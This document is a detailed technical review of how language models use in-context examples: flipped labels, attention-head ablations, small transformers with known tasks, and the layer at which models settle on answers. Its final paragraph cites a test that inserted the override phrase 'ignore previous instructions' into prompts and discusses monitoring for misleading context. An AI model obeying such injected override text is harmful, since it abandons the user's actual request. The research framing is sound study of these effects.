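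Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two abilities the names that later papers use. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels but not the way they are paired:

p(answer | query, pairs) = p(answer | query, inputs, labels)

Task learning depends on how the examples pair inputs with labels. Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. They measured task recognition with random labels, and task learning with arbitrary symbols that they reassigned for every prompt. With random labels and eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance, but larger models and more examples hardly improved accuracy. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did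 about as well with symbols as with correct ordinary labels.

This shows that large models use the pairs, but not that they learn a new task from them. A model that already recognises sentiment only needs to find out whether "0" or "1" stands for positive. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

### Retests on newer models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. On sentences from film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so the flipped labels affected its answers, but it didn't follow them consistently. On a task about duplicate questions, accuracy rose from 41% without examples to 72% with flipped examples and 78% with correct ones. Even examples with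 wrong labels can therefore give a model useful information about a task it does poorly without them.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped meanings from a few examples, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion. Sentiment accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, the most tested. Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for tasks with two labels. Each of Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an ordinary instruction to classify the text, which contradicted the flipped examples.

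The random-label result has reappeared in models that process sound. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips in prompts for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models still answered in the right format, and on tasks with two or four possible labels they relied little on which clip went with which label.

Random labels do little harm partly because they still show the model all the possible answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested what happens when the examples show only one answer. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters saw eight examples, each a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" followed by "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", the models preferred "dog" for at most 12% of the new dog descriptions, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels equally. Qwen3-8B scored 0% with eight "cat" labels, but 42% when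 one of the eight was "dog".

Liu then labelled the examples with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models gave these words a combined probability of 42–67% and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a mixture of nonsense labels should be uninformative. But after eight nonsense labels, an ideal Bayesian predictor would also expect another nonsense label. The result is better evidence against a simpler version of selection, in which the model recognises the topic and then answers with its usual words.

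*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) ran a stricter test by changing the inputs. It replaced some of the words in a prompt according to a random but consistent code, so that "love", for instance, always became "today". A control version used a new random replacement each time a word appeared. Text from either version is unlikely to resemble anything in training, so a model that only selects known tasks should do equally badly on both, while a model that learns from the example pairs should do better with the consistent code.

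With 20 examples in the prompt, the consistent code gave higher accuracy than the control in 13 of 16 comparisons across four models and four datasets. The gains were modest, at most 9.5 points. On product reviews, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.3% with the consistent code and 64.7% with the control, a difference of 7.6 points that grew to 10.1 with 50 examples.

The model may have learned only that "today" kept appearing in positive reviews, not that it stood for "love". Either way, it used information that was available only in the pairs, so pure selection can't explain the gain. The difference was no larger in Llama-3.1-70B than in the 8-billion-weight model. This counts against the idea that all learning from examples grows with model size, although the two models come from the same family and the test covers only one kind of learning.

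### Removing two kinds of attention head

Removing attention heads provides a more indirect test. A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it can identify a task but not the particular pairs in one prompt. An induction head copies from the current prompt. If few-shot performance depends mainly on selecting a task, removing the function-vector heads should reduce that performance more than removing the induction heads.

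In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They ranked the heads by each mechanism, then removed between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations in each prompt.

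Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest Pythia model, the two removals had similar effects. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but this comparison was misleading because some induction heads were also function-vector heads. Although few heads ranked in the top 2% for both mechanisms, heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other, so the two sets overlapped more as Yin and Steinhardt removed more heads.

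The test was therefore repeated with the top 2% of function-vector heads protected from removal. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did damage when the top induction heads were protected instead.

This may also explain some of the earlier evidence for induction heads. Both kinds of head attend to the answers in the demonstrations, so blocking the induction pattern could disable both mechanisms. The results also depend on the measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which tracks how much prediction improves over a long text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights.

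Some induction heads also seem to turn into function-vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

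One explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the function-vector heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention becomes more varied. The removal tests count against this second explanation, since function-vector heads with low induction scores were also important. But some function-vector heads never showed much induction, which the developmental account doesn't explain. To test that account directly, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

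In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads for recognition and learning. A recognition head's output lies largely in the subspace spanned by the unembedding vectors of the possible labels, so it can raise "positive" and "negative" together. A learning head favours the correct label over the others. For example, if one head adds 3 to both logits, the model becomes more likely to answer with one of the two labels. If another head adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative", it shifts the model towards "positive".

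In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in roughly the top 20% of recognition heads, but only in the top 50% of learning heads. So even induction heads, which copy from the examples, seem to contribute mainly by indicating which answers are possible. However, a high learning score alone doesn't show that the model learned a rule from the prompt, because a head can also favour the correct label if the model already knew, for example, that "wonderful" is a positive word.

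The two abilities may also compete during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found such competition in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Small transformers with known training tasks

When researchers train a small transformer on artificial sequences, they can list every task in its training data, which nobody can do for a large model. They can then calculate what an ideal selector or an ideal learner would predict.

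A simple test could train a model on sequences of two symbols, A and B, some from a process that switches symbol 90% of the time and others from a process that switches 10% of the time. The model would then receive a long sequence from a new process that switches 70% of the time. A model that selects between the two familiar processes will settle on the 90% process, because each switch multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, each repeat divides them by nine, and the sequence contains more switches than repeats. It will then predict a switch with 90% probability, whereas a model that estimates the rate from the sequence will predict about 70%. Selection has an advantage on short sequences from a familiar process, because recognising one of two processes takes fewer observations than estimating a rate.

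In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on different numbers of ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They found separate circuits for the two strategies.

The estimating circuit is a form of induction head. It averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, which gives the observed frequency of each next state. It therefore works for any chain, including new ones.

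Gibson and colleagues call the circuit that selects a "task recognition head". Its first attention layer records the previous state at each position, as in an induction head, but then the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP, ψ, combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

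φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

The first MLP has to be nonlinear. If λ processed the two states separately and added the results, the average would show how often each state occurs but not which states follow which. For example, ABABAB and AAABBB contain the same number of each letter, so only the pairs of adjacent letters distinguish them.

Gibson and colleagues used patching to test the average φ, which is a task vector. They took φ from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted the next state using chain B's probabilities. Results from linear decoders suggested that φ represents how likely each training chain is, rather than the transition probabilities. This is the internal belief that the Bayesian account describes, in a case where researchers know all the possible tasks.

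The number of training chains determined which circuit formed. With fewer than about 94, the model memorised the chains and did badly on new ones. With more, it developed the induction circuit first but could switch to memorising with further training. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated from how long this switch takes with smaller numbers of chains, and estimate that it stops happening at about 7,000. They attribute the lower threshold to which circuit develops faster during training. When they slowed the induction circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

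In their simplified network with a task-vector circuit but no induction head, a large enough φ could also support accurate predictions for new chains if the training chains were varied enough. So a successful task vector doesn't prove that the model is retrieving a stored task, which weakens a common argument for selection.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied how both abilities can exist in one model. Their small transformers learned to predict rolls of loaded dice, linear regressions and Markov chains. They defined the task vector θ_k as the average state for task k, after a long context, minus the average state over all tasks. In the middle layers, the states were approximately

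state ≈ overall average + Σ β_k θ_k + a part for the current token

where the weights β_k are at least zero and add up to 1. These weights closely tracked the exact Bayesian probability of each task. If the rolls so far made one of three dice 70% likely, its weight would be about 0.7. When Yan and colleagues replaced the weights with others chosen at random, the model's predictions moved toward the mixture that the new weights implied. The remaining divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains.

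To encourage the model to learn new tasks as well, they trained it on many rare tasks and three common ones, which supplied 90% of the training sequences. With enough rare tasks, the model could handle tasks it had never seen, and its states for them lay almost entirely outside the subspace of the three common tasks' vectors. Random directions would also lie mostly outside that subspace, so they looked for a second subspace that the new tasks depend on and removed each subspace in turn. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the model lost with each removal.

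| Kind of task | Task-vector subspace removed: common tasks | Task-vector subspace removed: new tasks | Second subspace removed: common tasks | Second subspace removed: new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100% the predictions are worse than they would be without it. Removing random directions reduced the context's benefit by 3% or less. Yan and colleagues found the second subspace by optimising on rare tasks, so its large effect on new tasks is less surprising than its small effect on common ones. The removals are strong evidence that these models select familiar tasks and learn new ones through different parts of their internal states.

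The cause of the change to learning is less certain. Adding rare tasks also left less training data for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per rare task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. A wider network only delayed it. So in their set-up, the scarcity of data per task seems to have mattered more than the network's storage capacity. Gibson and colleagues stress storage capacity in explaining their upper threshold.

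Yan and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used word tasks such as antonyms, along with versions of these tasks with an unnatural change to the input or the answer. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, the states for ordinary tasks approached the right task vector as demonstrations were added, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to the task-vector subspace. They did not remove either subspace in these models, so the results show a similar geometry but not that the models depend on the subspaces in the same way.

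The small models do not always fit this description. When Yan and colleagues hid a long string of matching brackets among random tokens, the model had to keep track of the whole string so far, and its states did not settle into a sum of a task vector and a token vector. The same might happen in some natural tasks, such as following a long argument.

### The same examples in the prompt or in training

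If examples teach a model, they might change its internal features in the same way as fine-tuning on those examples. The gradient-descent account doesn't strictly require this, but a close match would support the account, and a large difference would limit the comparison with training.

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B classify pairs of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud", with a straight line separating the two classes. They gave the model up to 200 examples per class, either in the prompt or as training data, in the same order, then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs. In-context learning and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speed.

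The results inside the model were quite different. Confavreux and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states for different inputs. After fine-tuning, the states in the middle layers collapsed into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. With the examples in the prompt, the states in every layer kept much more information about the individual numbers. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights reduced the collapse but left the pattern much closer to full fine-tuning than to in-context learning. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast.

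The errors suggest that the model used habits from its earlier training even though the labels were new. With few examples, it tended to reuse the label of an example that shared a number with the query. It also favoured the boundary that separates pairs by which number is larger. When the "Baz" and "Rud" examples strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation, so it gave every query the same label. Less regular orders had little or no effect.

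Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is closer to inference guided by earlier training than to literal gradient descent. Their behavioural evidence for guided inference is stronger than their internal evidence against gradient descent. They compared only one family of simple tasks and did not test whether the preserved features cause the different errors. A fit that exists only in the model's states would also not be expected to collapse its features as changing the weights does, so the preserved features do not rule out such a fit.

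### Which prediction held, and when

The selection prediction was most accurate for familiar tasks with random labels, as long as the prompt still showed all the possible answers. It was least accurate for text-davinci-002 with flipped labels and for large models with arbitrary symbols, where the models' accuracy came close to the fitting prediction. Giving an 8-billion-weight model eight flipped examples produced a result about halfway between the two predictions. With the word codes, learning had a small but real effect at both 8 and 70 billion weights.

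The small transformers may explain this mixture, because a single network can contain both mechanisms and use the one that suits the sequence. Which one they used depended on whether the task was in the training data and how much data there was for it. Neither is known for most prompts given to a large language model, so a correct answer on an unusual task may still come from selecting a similar task seen in training.

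## At which layer the model settles on an answer

When examples with flipped labels change a model's answer from "negative" to "positive", the wrong answer must rank first from some layer onward. The depth of that layer is a clue to how the examples work. If they change how the model interprets the text it has to classify, a run with flipped labels should differ from an ordinary run in the early layers. If the model interprets the text as usual and then copies a false label, the runs should differ only in the late layers.

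The commitment layer is the earliest layer after which the leading answer no longer changes. If a(k) is the leading answer at layer k and L is the last layer,

commitment layer = the smallest ℓ with a(k) = a(L) for every k from ℓ to L

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) applies the same definition to models that make predictions from tables of data, and calls it "stabilization depth". To find this depth in a language model, a researcher decodes the last token's state at every layer with the logit lens and notes which permitted answer scores highest. The invented numbers below are for an eight-layer model judging the review "a dull, clumsy film".

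| Layer | Correct examples: "negative" | Correct examples: "positive" | Flipped examples: "negative" | Flipped examples: "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 9% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 15% | 35% | 38% |
| 7 | 75% | 12% | 20% | 65% |
| 8 | 85% | 10% | 12% | 80% |

With correct examples, "negative" leads at layer 2, falls behind at layer 3 and leads again from layer 4 on, so the commitment layer is 4. With flipped examples, "positive" takes the lead at layer 6 and keeps it.

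Other reasonable measures give different layers. With correct examples, the probability of "negative" rises most at layer 5, passes 50% at layer 6 and is still rising at layer 8. Published studies use several such measures, so "layer 18" in one paper and "layer 25" in another may not mark the same kind of event.

### Where correct and false demonstrations part

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) compared the effects of correct and false demonstrations at each layer of 11 models with up to 20 billion weights. They used 14 text classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. The false prompts gave every example of a class the same wrong label, so all the sports articles might be labeled "business". To correct for a model's general preference for some labels, they compared the probability of the true label with its usual level on that dataset.

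In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false demonstrations. In later layers, it kept rising with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this the critical layer and define it as the point where the gap in accuracy reaches half its final size. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B.

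With false demonstrations, a model that stopped partway through therefore did better than the whole model, which Halawi and colleagues call "overthinking". They removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16 to see which were responsible:

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, false demonstrations | Accuracy, correct demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
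| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads caused nearly all of the damage in the late layers. However, removing them restored only about 10 of the 28 points lost to false demonstrations, so much of the damage had already occurred by layer 16. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads did not help.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query and promote those labels. They scored each head by

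score = A_same − A_other / (number of labels − 1)

where A_same is the head's total attention to the labels of examples in the query's class, and A_other is its attention to the remaining labels. They calculated the scores on a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. When the query was "beet", for example, one head attended to the false label "sport" after other vegetables.

Removing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets. It had little effect on accuracy with correct demonstrations, and removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The heads were chosen using the toy task, but removing them also reduced the gap on real datasets, which suggests that they copy labels in general.

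When only half of the labels were false, however, removing the heads reduced the gap by 15% on average and widened it on some datasets. Halawi and colleagues also tried 15 prompt formats for one film-review task. With false demonstrations, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them. In four others it never rose, and one format worked badly even with correct demonstrations.

A further test replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With false demonstrations, the middle layers then did no better than chance. Their correct answers seem to depend on labels whose ordinary meaning fits the task, which the model would need to recognise a familiar task. The late heads add information from the example pairs in the prompt. "Overthinking" is a fitting name only if those pairs are wrong, since the late layers are useful when a user wants the labels swapped.

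Liu found a similar reversal in prompts where all eight examples had the label "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly all dog descriptions at layers 9 to 11. By layer 14, it ranked "dog" higher for none of them, compared with about half when the labels were balanced.

Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But when the labels were balanced, the lens also put "dog" ahead almost every time at layers 9 to 11, although the model's final answers were no better than chance. The test used only dog descriptions, so a lens that favoured "dog" at those layers for any description would give the same result.

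The patching results don't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that the balanced prompt itself gave. Patching four heads recovered 88% of the difference. Yet setting the main label-promoting heads to zero did not restore "dog", and it also made the model worse with balanced labels. Those heads apparently promote whatever labels appear in the prompt, so removing them also removes useful information.

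### Examples that conflict with each other or with the facts

In these experiments, false labels contradict something the model learned in training. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, avoided this by choosing tasks that their four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models could do only with examples. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. In "4 ? 2 = 6, 5 ? 3 = 8, 3 ? 2 = 6", the first two examples fit addition and the last fits multiplication.

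A single false example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and it still lowered accuracy when the other seven examples were correct. The size of the drop depended on the false example's position in the list. When the false example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B followed that example's rule 81% of the time, so most of these errors were not random.

Linear probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but under the logit lens both rules had almost no probability until the late layers. At the last layer shown, the correct rule averaged 39% and the false one 22%. Without a false example, the figures were 53% and 0%.

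Jiao and colleagues describe this as two phases, in which the conflict arises first and the model resolves it late. But in these averages, the correct rule led almost as soon as either rule became visible. The averages therefore show the two rules competing late but no late switch in which rule leads, although averaging could hide a switch on a minority of prompts.

Removing attention heads gave evidence of causes at both depths. In the early and middle layers, some heads attended mostly to one position in the list, and their output changed a lot when the example there was false. In the late layers, the output of other heads supported the correct rule less. Removing a few heads raised accuracy by at most 11% in relative terms for the early group, in Llama-3.2-3B, and 10% for the late group, in Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-4B, no choice of heads to remove raised it by as much as 2%. The gains from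 the early group show that a decision visible only in the late layers can have causes in much earlier layers.

The examples can also agree with each other and contradict the facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 test items in which several examples follow a pseudoscientific rule. The wording hints that the rule is, say, someone's personal theory, but does not call it false. The main measure is

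reality rate = factual answers / (factual answers + answers that follow the false rule)

Of six widely used models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, at 55%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash the lowest, at 14%. Among Qwen3 base models, the rate fell from 27.6% with 0.6 billion weights to 24.1% with 14 billion, while scores on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%. The larger models were slightly easier to mislead, but the 3.5-point drop mainly shows that size did not protect them. The demonstrations were the main cause, since removing them raised the rate by about 30 points on average.

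Some of these answers may not be mistakes. When a prompt lists worked examples, the model is normally expected to continue the pattern, and in experiments with flipped labels, doing so counts as successful learning. Here the model has to infer from a hint that it should not continue the pattern.

To find the cause inside Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that became more active when the prompt included the demonstrations and that directly pushed the output toward the false rule's answer. The top candidates were mostly in layers 33 to 35, the last three of the model's 36 layers. But the search covered only layers 24 to 35, and neurons near the output are the most likely to affect it directly, so the result identifies a late part of the process without showing where the model is first misled.

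The neurons' causal effect was also small. Resetting the top 50 to the values they take without demonstrations moved the margin between the factual and false answers by 0.07, while resetting matched control neurons had almost no effect. On a logit scale, a shift of 0.07 changes the odds between the two answers by about 7%. Most of the demonstrations' influence must pass through other parts of the model.

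### The hard decision layer

A multiple-choice question restricts the answer to a few letters, so their ranking is easy to follow through the network. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tracks this ranking in four instruction-tuned models, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. It defines the hard decision layer as the layer where the option the model finally chooses makes its largest jump in average rank.

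| Model | Hard decision layer | Share of depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% |

Each model settled on an answer at the same layer for nearly every dataset. The exceptions were Llama and Granite, which settled at layers 23 and 33 on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA. In Qwen and Llama, offering three or five options instead of four did not change the layer. Fine-tuning on 8,000 to 10,000 questions didn't change it either, except that Llama's layer for SuperGPQA moved back from 23 to 18.

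Qwen's accuracy jumped sharply at layer 25. On a dataset of common-sense questions, the lens gave 26% accuracy before that layer, about the same as guessing, and 87% at that layer. The final accuracy was 86%.

Every model must have a layer with the largest jump, so the more interesting findings are that this hard decision layer stays in the same place and that, in Qwen, little changes after it. The name suits Llama less well, because many of its answers changed after its hard decision layer, layer 18, and so had later commitment layers. On one science dataset, Llama's accuracy was 59% at layer 18 and 74% at the end. On another dataset, the option it eventually chose had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, where 1 would mean it was already first on every question.

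The labels mattered too. With Roman numerals in place of letters, Qwen's largest jump stayed at layer 25, but accuracy was 57% there and 77% at the end. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Roman numerals are rarer than letters in the multiple-choice questions used for training.

Given this result, the jump may instead mark the point where the model converts a chosen answer into its label. A model might settle on "Cairo" at layer 15 and on "C" at layer 25, and a lens that tracks only the letters would detect the second event. The study has no patching experiment that could separate the two events.

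### An instruction not to say a word

Instructions can also oppose the answer that a model would otherwise give. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. If P_0 is the probability of the word without the ban, the chance of a violation was roughly

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P_0))

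The formula gives 5% for a word the model would almost never output and 45% for one it would almost certainly output. Results for individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

The model has 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability, with or without the ban. From layer 22 on, its probability rose. When the ban worked, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. When the ban failed, it kept rising. For words with P_0 of at least 80%, the final averages were:

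| Outcome of the ban | Probability without the ban | Probability with the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model avoided the word | 93% | 22% |
| The model used the word | 94% | 86% |

In both groups, the late MLPs raised the word's logit and attention in the last layers lowered it. When the ban failed, the MLPs raised it more (12.4 logits at layer 27, compared with 9.7 when the ban worked) and attention lowered it less (0.8 compared with 1.2). Rana calculated these contributions to the output directly, so they do not show what caused the difference.

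Banning a word raised its probability instead of lowering it in 27% of the cases where the ban failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. This was a more useful sign of failure than attention. Attention to the forbidden word exceeded attention to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so the popular explanation that naming a word draws the model's attention to it can't account for why a ban fails.

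Rana then patched states from the run without the ban into the run with it, at the position where the answer begins. Patches up to layer 17 had no effect. The ban may still have influenced those layers, because later layers can get information about the instruction from its own position in the prompt.

Patching at the last layer always restores the prediction the model makes without the ban, since only the unembedding follows. In successful cases, this raised the word's probability by 38 points. Patching at layer 24 or 25 raised it by only 2 to 7 points, so the last two layers could apply most of the ban again to a state from a run without it. Patching gives stronger evidence of a late decision than the lens curves, because it tests what the remaining layers do.

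In failed cases, the same patch lowered the forbidden word's probability, by up to 15 percentage points at layer 24. There the ban had shifted the state toward that word.

### Checking the logit lens

Most of these results rely on the logit lens, which can place a decision at too late a layer if middle layers store answers in a different format from the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A flat line at zero in the first 20 layers may therefore mean that the model has no answer yet, or that it stores one in a form the lens cannot decode.

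The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the map improves decoding but gives a less faithful picture of when the model has finished its computation. The map may do some of the computation left to later layers, which can make the model appear to settle on an answer earlier than it does.

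A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a middle state would affect the final state on average. With J_ℓ as the matrix of these average effects, it computes

logits(ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h(ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. Results so far are mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for hidden answers in an Italian model, Minerva-7B. In the middle of the network, the Jacobian lens found four that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens found none that the Jacobian lens missed. In the early layers, each found a few that the other missed, which looks like noise. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

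The layer at which a model seems to settle on an answer can depend heavily on the method used to measure it, even for the same choice. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined 30 items on which a model silently favours one of two answers. The preference appeared at a median layer of 4.5 in a logit-lens comparison of the two answers' first tokens, at layer 11 in a set of internal features linked to the choice, and at layer 15 in a measure based on attention alone. The paper concludes that its features detect a consequence of the preference rather than its origin. Without the logit-lens comparison, layer 11 would have looked like where the model decides.

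Decoding also provides little evidence about cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model carries an error in its written reasoning through to its answer. Steering along the probe's direction had no effect at any layer or strength. An apparent rise in error rates from 5% to 30% in an early summary came from pooling groups of examples whose error rates differed from the start.

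*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of written reasoning, provides the most extensive check on the logit lens. It used the lens to estimate when a model had settled on the answer it would eventually write, then compared the results with those of Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into a different prompt and lets the model put it into words. The two methods agreed on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected an answer and the logit lens did not, so the lens's errors were mostly failures to detect an answer the model had already settled on.

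For a causal test, Li and colleagues weakened the answer in the state itself. If d is the unit vector for the answer token, they computed

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, this removes the part of the state that lies along d. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four depths and measured how often an answer changed between right and wrong. This rate reached 23% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and 38% for a reasoning model of the same size on a planning task. For a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on the planning task, it reached 55%, with a clear peak in the late layers. The effect was strongest in the late layers for several combinations of model and task, but this does not show that answers settle late on every task.

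The percentages are also upper estimates, because Li and colleagues report results at the strength with the largest effect, and any strength α above 1 pushes the state away from the answer instead of only removing it. The 32-billion-weight models had only 20 questions per test. The results support the claim that the decoded answer affects the output, but they don't establish the layer at which it starts to do so.

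### Whether context moves the commitment layer

Several findings suggest that context mostly changes which answer the model settles on and has little effect on the layer at which it settles. The hard decision layer stayed the same across most datasets, and GPT-J's critical layer was nearly the same for film reviews and news articles. In Rana's experiment, the forbidden word became readable at about layer 22 with or without the ban. The layer at which answers become readable seems to depend mainly on the model and the form of the answer.

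The commitment layer can still move within that range. If the true label leads at layer 13 but loses the lead by layer 20 when the demonstrations are false, the model commits later than it would with correct demonstrations, as in the invented table. It also commits later if a forbidden word leads until layer 25 and then loses the lead. Halawi and colleagues and Rana report averages over many prompts, so they don't show how often this happens on individual questions. It is still the most natural reading of their curves, and it suggests that context delays commitment when it conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise give.

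There is more direct evidence that the format of the prompt affects the depth. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, measured how far each layer's decoded prediction is from the model's own final one:

gap(ℓ) = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L)

In six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version had a larger gap in the late layers than its base version, so it settled on an answer later. Its leading token also changed more often in the remaining layers. To isolate the effect of the prompt, Zhou fed the models the same text with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The instruction-tuned model's late gap exceeded the base model's by 1.18 nats with the template and 0.55 nats without it (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The template therefore accounted for about half of the delay.

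Zhou also moved the delay between the two models by swapping their late MLPs. Putting the instruction-tuned model's late MLPs into the base model increased the base model's late gap by 0.34 nats, while a random change of matched size added almost nothing. The reverse swap reduced the instruction-tuned model's gap by 0.51 nats.

This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning left the hard decision layer in place, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou compared predictions over the whole vocabulary, which can keep changing long after one of the four answer letters has become more likely than the other three. The fine-tuning in the multiple-choice study was also much lighter than the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

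Context affects the model well before any answer takes the lead. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found the same order as the experiment with country-capital prompts, in which the model first processes the demonstrations and later transfers information to the last token. Jiao and colleagues' removal of early heads is also consistent with this order. Context can therefore influence the model early even when the commitment layer is late, and a monitor that reads only the leading answer would detect that influence late.

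A late change of answer might still be a sign that something in the prompt has misled the model. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues added "ignore previous instructions" and a request for a fixed output to prompts for GPT-NeoX. The model was more accurate when stopped at layer 20 than when run in full. But late changes often improve the answer, so stopping early would also discard good answers. Llama, for example, gained 15 points after its hard decision layer.

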